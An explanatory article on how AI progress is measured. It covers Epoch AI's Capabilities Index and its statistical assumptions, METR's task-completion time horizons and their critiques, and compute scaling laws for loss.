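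### Four readings of a jump

When a new model scores far above its predecessor on one benchmark, the cause may be a threshold effect, a change in test conditions, targeted training, or a real change in the rate of progress. These can occur together, but there is a different way to check for each.

Rescoring the same answers with partial credit, or with the probability of the right answer, tests for a threshold effect. If only percentages are available, converting them to log-odds removes at least the distortion from the S-curve. Plotting easy and hard tasks separately also helps, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). If the jump then shrinks to the usual step between models, the scoring produced it.

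Testers can check whether a change in test conditions contributed to a jump by rerunning the old model with the new model's prompt, scaffold, token limit and number of attempts. If the old model's score also rises, the new conditions account for that part of the jump. Differences in inference compute, as in o3's result on the ARC-AGI puzzles, need particular care because a model may be able to use a larger budget only if it was trained to.

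Targeted training should raise scores on the familiar test more than on unfamiliar tests of the same ability. If the models are open, testers can also give them all the same practice before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with three model families. Before practice, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute along nearly the same line. For closed models, testers can do a rougher check by comparing a score with the model's other results. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than they would have predicted from its general level, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code.

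A real change in the rate of progress should appear on several unrelated benchmarks under fixed conditions, and later models should stay on the steeper trend. A single model above the old trend may be a one-off gain, and statistical tests for a change in slope need many models.

There is little doubt that OpenAI's o1 was much better than GPT-4o at the questions in GPQA Diamond, but scores on this one benchmark can't establish that progress had sped up. In Epoch AI's tests, scores rose by 18 points in the eleven months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 27 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, so the gain per month more than doubled. After adjusting for the 25% that guessing earns and converting to log-odds, the gains are 1.7 and 1.5 units, and the monthly rate rose by about 40%. Even that increase is doubtful, because GPT-4's score of 31% is so close to the guessing floor that a small error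 in it changes the log-odds a lot. If its true score were 28%, the two rates would be about equal.

### Plateaus near the ceiling

Scores can level off near the top of a benchmark even while AI keeps improving. MMLU scores rose 42.5 points in the three years before GPT-4, but only 3.8 points in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Faulty questions cap MMLU scores near 93.5%, which left GPT-4 only about 7.1 points to gain. GPT-4.1 closed more than half of that gap.

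In log-odds, again allowing for guessing, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 on MMLU is about 0.8 units if the highest achievable score is 93.5%, and 0.4 if it is 100%. The estimated speed of progress changes by a factor of two depending on the assumed share of faulty questions, so MMLU can no longer show whether progress is slowing. A harder test can still show this. On GPQA Diamond, the record rose from 31% to 82% over nearly the same period.

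Scores can also stall at the bottom. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

A stall in the middle of the score range is more informative than one near the ceiling, but it may still come from the mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half very hard, and a model solves 98% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. A gain of one log-odds unit on both halves raises the score to only 52%, because the model already solved nearly all the easy tasks and still fails nearly all the hard ones. A plateau is better evidence of a real slowdown if it appears well below the ceiling on several benchmarks whose tasks cover a wide range of difficulty.

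Small gains near a ceiling can also matter a great deal in practice. Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps a model can complete half the time as ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the model's reliability per step and errors are assumed to be independent. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% doubles that number from 69 to 138. On a benchmark of single steps, the same half-point gain would be hard to distinguish from noise.

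## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

A benchmark can only distinguish models whose ability is close to its difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, which is shorter than most of the trends researchers want to study. A nearly saturated benchmark gives only a little information. In the toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark locates a model on Epoch AI's capability index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points.

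Researchers can build a longer trend if some models have taken both the old test and its harder successor. Those models' scores show how much harder the new test is, so researchers can compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new one.

### Joining two benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, borrowed the idea from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. They give each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, its difficulty D and its slope α. The predicted score is

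score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and α = 1. The formula then makes a model's capability equal to the log-odds of its score. A score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and a score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, so the two models are 3 units apart. Now add a harder benchmark and two more models:

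| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 4 | not tested | 88% | 5 |

Models 2 and 3 have scores on both benchmarks, and the easy one puts them 1 unit apart. Their scores on the hard benchmark have log-odds of about −2 and −1, also 1 unit apart, so the hard benchmark's slope is 1 as well. Model 3 is 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model 4 is 2 units above it, at 5, which puts it 6 units ahead of model 1, although the two have no benchmark in common. Model 4 would score over 99% on the easy benchmark and model 1 would score about 2% on the hard one, so neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap.

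The result depends heavily on the models in the overlap. If model 2 had scored 5% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%, the slope would be about 2, the difficulty 2.5 and model 4's capability 3.5. Model 4's lead over model 3 would then shrink from 3 units to 1.5.

### Fitting 1,324 scores at once

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, which often use different scaffolds for different models. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. To keep enough overlap, the researchers left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

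The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the values to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. It also applies a small penalty to large values (regularization), which discourages extreme estimates where data are scarce. This usually takes a few seconds.

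The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

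On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. Among models that were the best available at their release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers have also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress, to forecast, and to look for accelerations.

The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard those benchmarks are.

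### How well the predictions match

One check is to compare the scores the formula predicts with the actual ones. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for a model with one number per AI system, but the program fitted that number to these same scores, so this is an easier test than predicting new ones.

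The second check compared the capability estimates with time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured for some of the same systems. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of these systems, then tested it on the other 40%. R² was 0.85. On this line, an increase of one unit in capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

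Any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate, so 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with single benchmarks is more informative. GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a close fit is easy to get with so few. Combining benchmarks seems to remove some of the noise and specialization of each one.

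### The ECI and Anthropic's version

Google DeepMind funded the paper, and Epoch AI turned the paper's method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates regularly. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index of 41 benchmarks, but the set keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced seven additions. Every new result goes into a joint fit, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model.

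For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the paper's scores to more convenient numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

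These are some of the scores Epoch AI had calculated by 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
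| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

Claude Fable 5 held the record, but its interval overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.5 Pro's, so the data don't establish which was better. By November, newer models had scored well above both. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and that the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

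That month Epoch AI also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

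The new method's formula for random error can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This is plausible because, with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99% does. Epoch AI reduces the risk by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but it keeps those models' extreme scores.

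Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, notes that the method can place a model using any subset of the benchmarks. Anthropic can therefore score a model before release with tests that outsiders have never seen. But few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the distances are poorly determined, as in the example with four models. An AECI score therefore can't be compared directly with an ECI score.

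Including unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, the public models alone fit a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the internal models did not.

### What a single number leaves out

A single number can summarize a model's capabilities because benchmark scores are highly correlated, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains. A model that is good at science questions is usually good at programming too. This could be because the abilities have a common source, or because developers work on all of them at once. In the second case, the correlation might weaken if developers began to specialize.

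Models' relative strengths already differ to some extent. Gemini models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on the image benchmark GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Claude models showed the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for the largest pattern that general capability doesn't explain and called it "Claudiness". Models with a lot of it are relatively good at long tasks that use tools, and relatively weak at images and maths.

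A second number for each model would capture some of what a single index misses. Epoch AI instead publishes separate indices for areas such as maths and software engineering, on the same scale as its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A maths score of 170 means a model does as well on maths benchmarks as the formula would predict for a model with a general ECI of 170.

Indices for individual subjects can rank the leading models differently from the general index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. (Astra's score had risen to 169 by November.) Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the general index would mislead a company choosing a model to write code.

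### Where the distances come from

The main objection to the ECI is that the benchmark scores determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them come from the curve Epoch AI assumes. Claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which a one-point rise means the same gain wherever it starts, like a one-degree rise on a thermometer. If a point near the top of the ECI represents a larger gain than a point near the bottom, a straight line on the chart doesn't mean steady progress.

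On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes about the same gain in capability as going from 95% to 98%, roughly one unit when the slope is 1. If capability instead rose in proportion to the score, the first step would be more than seven times as large as the second. Scores this sparse and noisy make it hard to rule out other S-shaped curves.

Using a different curve for every benchmark at once would probably change the details more than the overall picture, because models that are far apart on the ECI usually differ on many tests and would still be far apart. But a smooth trend is poor evidence that the intervals between scores are right. For the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, the correlation between ECI score and order of release, numbered 1 to 13, is 0.99. A chart of release order against date would look almost as convincing, but a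 company could make it rise faster by splitting one large upgrade into ten small releases.

A more serious problem is that the shape of the trend depends on the method's assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, which can only be shifted and stretched. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of its own shape, we could replace every capability C with eᶜ and redraw the curves so that all the predicted scores stayed the same. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady gain of one unit a year would become exponential growth. A different transformation would turn the same steady gain into a slowdown.

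Only the assumption of a shared shape excludes these alternatives, and there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share one. Without that assumption, the scores support only a ranking. Educational testers face a similar difficulty when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. The same children can appear to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, depending on the method. These testers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks, each reduced to a single score, and a couple of hundred models.

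Benchmark design adds to the problem because people build new benchmarks around tasks that the best models can't yet do reliably. Recently, many of these tasks have involved maths, programming and long chains of reasoning, which developers also train their models to do. If such tasks make up a larger share of the hard tests than of the easy ones, the meaning of "general capability" gradually shifts towards what the newest models are good at.

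Newer benchmarks may also separate models more finely than older ones. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction again relies on the shared curve, and an error in a slope changes the distances between models, as it did for model 4. Either effect could make progress appear to speed up or slow down, and these effects are one proposed explanation for the upward bend in the ECI in 2024.

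Even if the model fit the benchmark results perfectly, equal steps on the index might not be equal steps in capability. If all benchmarks had the same slope, each unit would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. The index would then be an interval scale for success on benchmarks, but the ability people care about could rise faster or more slowly than those odds. Psychologists have the same difficulty with IQ. People with higher scores tend to do better at many mental tasks, but we can't tell from the scores whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

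### What the index can still support

Epoch AI accepts part of this criticism. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and calls absolute values meaningless by themselves. It still holds that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

Epoch AI adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year is a straight line on an ECI chart but about sevenfold annual growth on a chart of time horizons. Both charts can be accurate, and neither linear nor exponential growth is the only correct description of progress.

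There is good evidence that the index reflects something real. The method uses no release dates or compute data, yet it places newer frontier models above older ones and predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks per model, and the Bayesian method barely changed the frontier scores. But both checks kept the logistic curve, so they provide little evidence about the intervals between scores. Refitting the index with curves of different shapes, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than it is, would be more informative. If the slope of the trend changed a lot, that would mean the slope depends more on the method than on the models.

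Developers may bias the data by publishing only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for training aimed at benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this training. If so, the ECI makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

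The ranking of models is the most reliable part of the index, provided the gaps between them are larger than the uncertainty. The ranking and the length of time a model held the lead stay the same no matter how the scale is stretched. *The Epoch Brief* of July 2026 reports that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The broad upward trend is also reliable, because newer frontier models beat older ones on many different tests.

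Estimates of the rate of progress are less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones, but this shows that progress sped up only if a point represents the same gain in capability in both periods. Even if it does, ratios of scores are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. For example, GPT-5's score is 19% higher than GPT-4's on the ECI scale but 66% higher on the scale in the paper.

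Converting an ECI score back into expected benchmark scores avoids most of these problems, since stretching the scale doesn't change the predictions. With the slopes and difficulty given above, the formula predicts scores of 99.3% for Astra and 99.8% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI, and 87% and 91% on WeirdML. The same 5-point ECI lead therefore corresponds to a gap of half a percentage point on ARC-AGI and about four percentage points on WeirdML.

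## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain doesn't show what new things a model can do. METR, the organisation whose results Ho and colleagues used to check their index, instead measures ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

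### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it tries to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Scoring is automatic. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, an earlier METR collection.

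METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For example, if three people finish in 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, METR multiplies the three times and takes the cube root, which gives one hour. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

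Each agent, meaning a model with its scaffold, then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's later tests). Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent must reach a threshold that represents human performance. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The fit gives each agent a horizon h, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%, and a steepness β, which determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

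Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 46 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 14 | 23% | −1.2 |

From one row to the next, human time doubles twice and the log-odds of success fall by 1.2, so β is 0.6 per doubling. The 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% success rate has log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below one hour. This is about 12 minutes. A gap of this size is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

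METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

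A horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human completion times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, an hour on METR's scale is 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code.

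### How fast the horizon has doubled

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. o3 was well above the line, which may mean that growth had sped up since 2024.

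The researchers were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks models find easy raises every model's horizon together and affects the slope less.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53. It also retested 14 models. These are some of their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals:

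| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's new estimates are lower for GPT-4's horizon and higher for the newer models' horizons, so the recent trend is steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

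Most of the change came from the tasks. METR thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Adding or revising just over half the suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so it is hard to fully trust a figure like 89 days.

The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. Task lengths are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most for comparing frontier models.

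### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 METR had few such tasks left, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Lee estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR calculates these intervals by randomly sampling task families, tasks and runs from its results, with replacement, and refitting the curve thousands of times. If a sample leaves out most of the few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted success rate barely drops across the suite's range of task lengths, and it reaches 50% only at a length far beyond the longest task. Errors on the low side are smaller because the model's many successes on shorter tasks keep the curve high at those lengths.

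With so few failures, the estimate also depends more on the details of the fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization (the penalty on extreme values). Correcting it reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at about 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The result caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus considered the alarm unjustified, pointing out that Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level and that plenty of room remained at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

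Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and the 80% horizon is a better guide for anyone who can't check the AI's work. But METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few flawed tasks could determine the result.

For the strongest models, people have extrapolated. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's AECI to infer that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the link between index scores and horizons still holds for tasks longer than METR's suite could reliably measure.

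### METR's November 2026 update

METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the capabilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They use a new modelling method, MCI, as well as time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the originals and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

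In one judgment task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit with how developers train models, because RL is much easier to apply to coding and maths than to something like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. However, the first result doesn't show how close the models came to designing a useful evaluation.

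Long tasks are also expensive to time. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR paid the people it timed on HCAST tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus performance bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At those rates, paying four people to work on one 40-hour task would cost $12,000 to $40,000. Many attempts also fail. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

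### Realism and baselines

In an essay published in edited form in Transformer, Witkin argues that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One reason is that the tasks are too tidy. The agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, single mistakes rarely ruin the result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

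Kwa and colleagues reported that models do worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that take humans just as long. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't come only from tidy tasks, but weaker evidence that it is informative about real jobs. A program scored even the messiest tasks, and METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole.

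Witkin also suspects contamination. He matched 35 of the study's 46 HCAST task families to a list of contamination risks. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, so models may have memorised some of the answers. Kwa and colleagues also found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified, with a doubling time of about 70 days, but OpenAI has since shown that this benchmark is badly contaminated. Kwa and colleagues' small test on unpublished changes to METR's software is more convincing. Agents did about as well on this test as the contractors' times would predict.

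His most serious complaint is about the human times. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, got about three successful attempts per HCAST task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, though bonuses for speed partly offset this. More importantly, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If everyone took twice as long as necessary, every true horizon would be half the published one, and AI would reach each horizon one doubling time later than the published trend shows.

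*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on the times humans take to complete the tasks. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

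One bias could still change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. Estimated times could instead make the slope too steep if METR set them too high for the longest tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's complete failure on tasks of two to four hours to the suite having only six of them, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. The larger suite reduces this risk, but it still has so few long tasks that a few of them can affect a model's measured horizon.

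Naam objects to the level of the horizon. Using company data and his own adjustments, he estimates that AI agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons he infers from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Differences in familiarity with the work could explain a large part of this gap, since METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than its maintainers. Messier tasks and errors in the extrapolation from ECI could explain some of the rest.

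The same kind of company data also shows rapid growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so the pace on real work seems to depend on how reliable the agent has to be.

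### What a doubling means

A horizon at one success rate can be converted to another only with an assumption about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human task time, however much of the task it has already done. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

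chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The horizon for any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. For this agent, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds. This is the earlier formula for a chain of independent steps, pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps.

The constant-hazard model is simple and gives definite predictions, but METR's fits don't match it exactly. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. GPT-5's results suggest that the mismatch arises because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solved some of them and never solved others, whereas it would have had similar success rates on all of them if the risk per minute were the same for every task. A mixture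 of easy and hard tasks makes the average success rate fall faster at first and more slowly later, even if the risk per minute is constant within each task.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the horizon's exponential growth reflects the choice of unit. The time people need for a task rises very steeply with its difficulty, and a model's horizon is roughly 10^(k × score), where the score is its total on METR's suite and k is a constant. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly over the 16 doublings between one second and 18 hours, each doubling of the horizon would shift the success curve by one doubling, adding a sixteenth of the tasks, or about six percentage points, to the score. A model family that gained six points every seven months would therefore double its horizon every seven months, so steady gains in points would correspond to exponential growth in hours, as with the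 ECI.

Lewis's argument doesn't invalidate the time horizon. Unlike points on METR's suite, hours of work are meaningful outside the test, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. But these facts alone don't make each doubling an equal gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. The curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,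 although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so frontier models crossed most of this flat stretch in about two years. Some of that rapid growth may therefore reflect tasks that took people longer but were hardly more difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so later doublings are easier to compare, at least up to the lengths where METR had to estimate most of the human times.

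## How capability depends on training compute

Benchmark indices and time horizons show how fast models have improved, but not why. One reason is that developers have trained successive models with far more compute. Researchers can predict quite well how extra compute will lower a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. It is much harder to predict how the lower loss will affect test scores.

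### Scaling laws for loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used scaling laws. The researchers trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. When the researchers divided compute well between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by about 11%.

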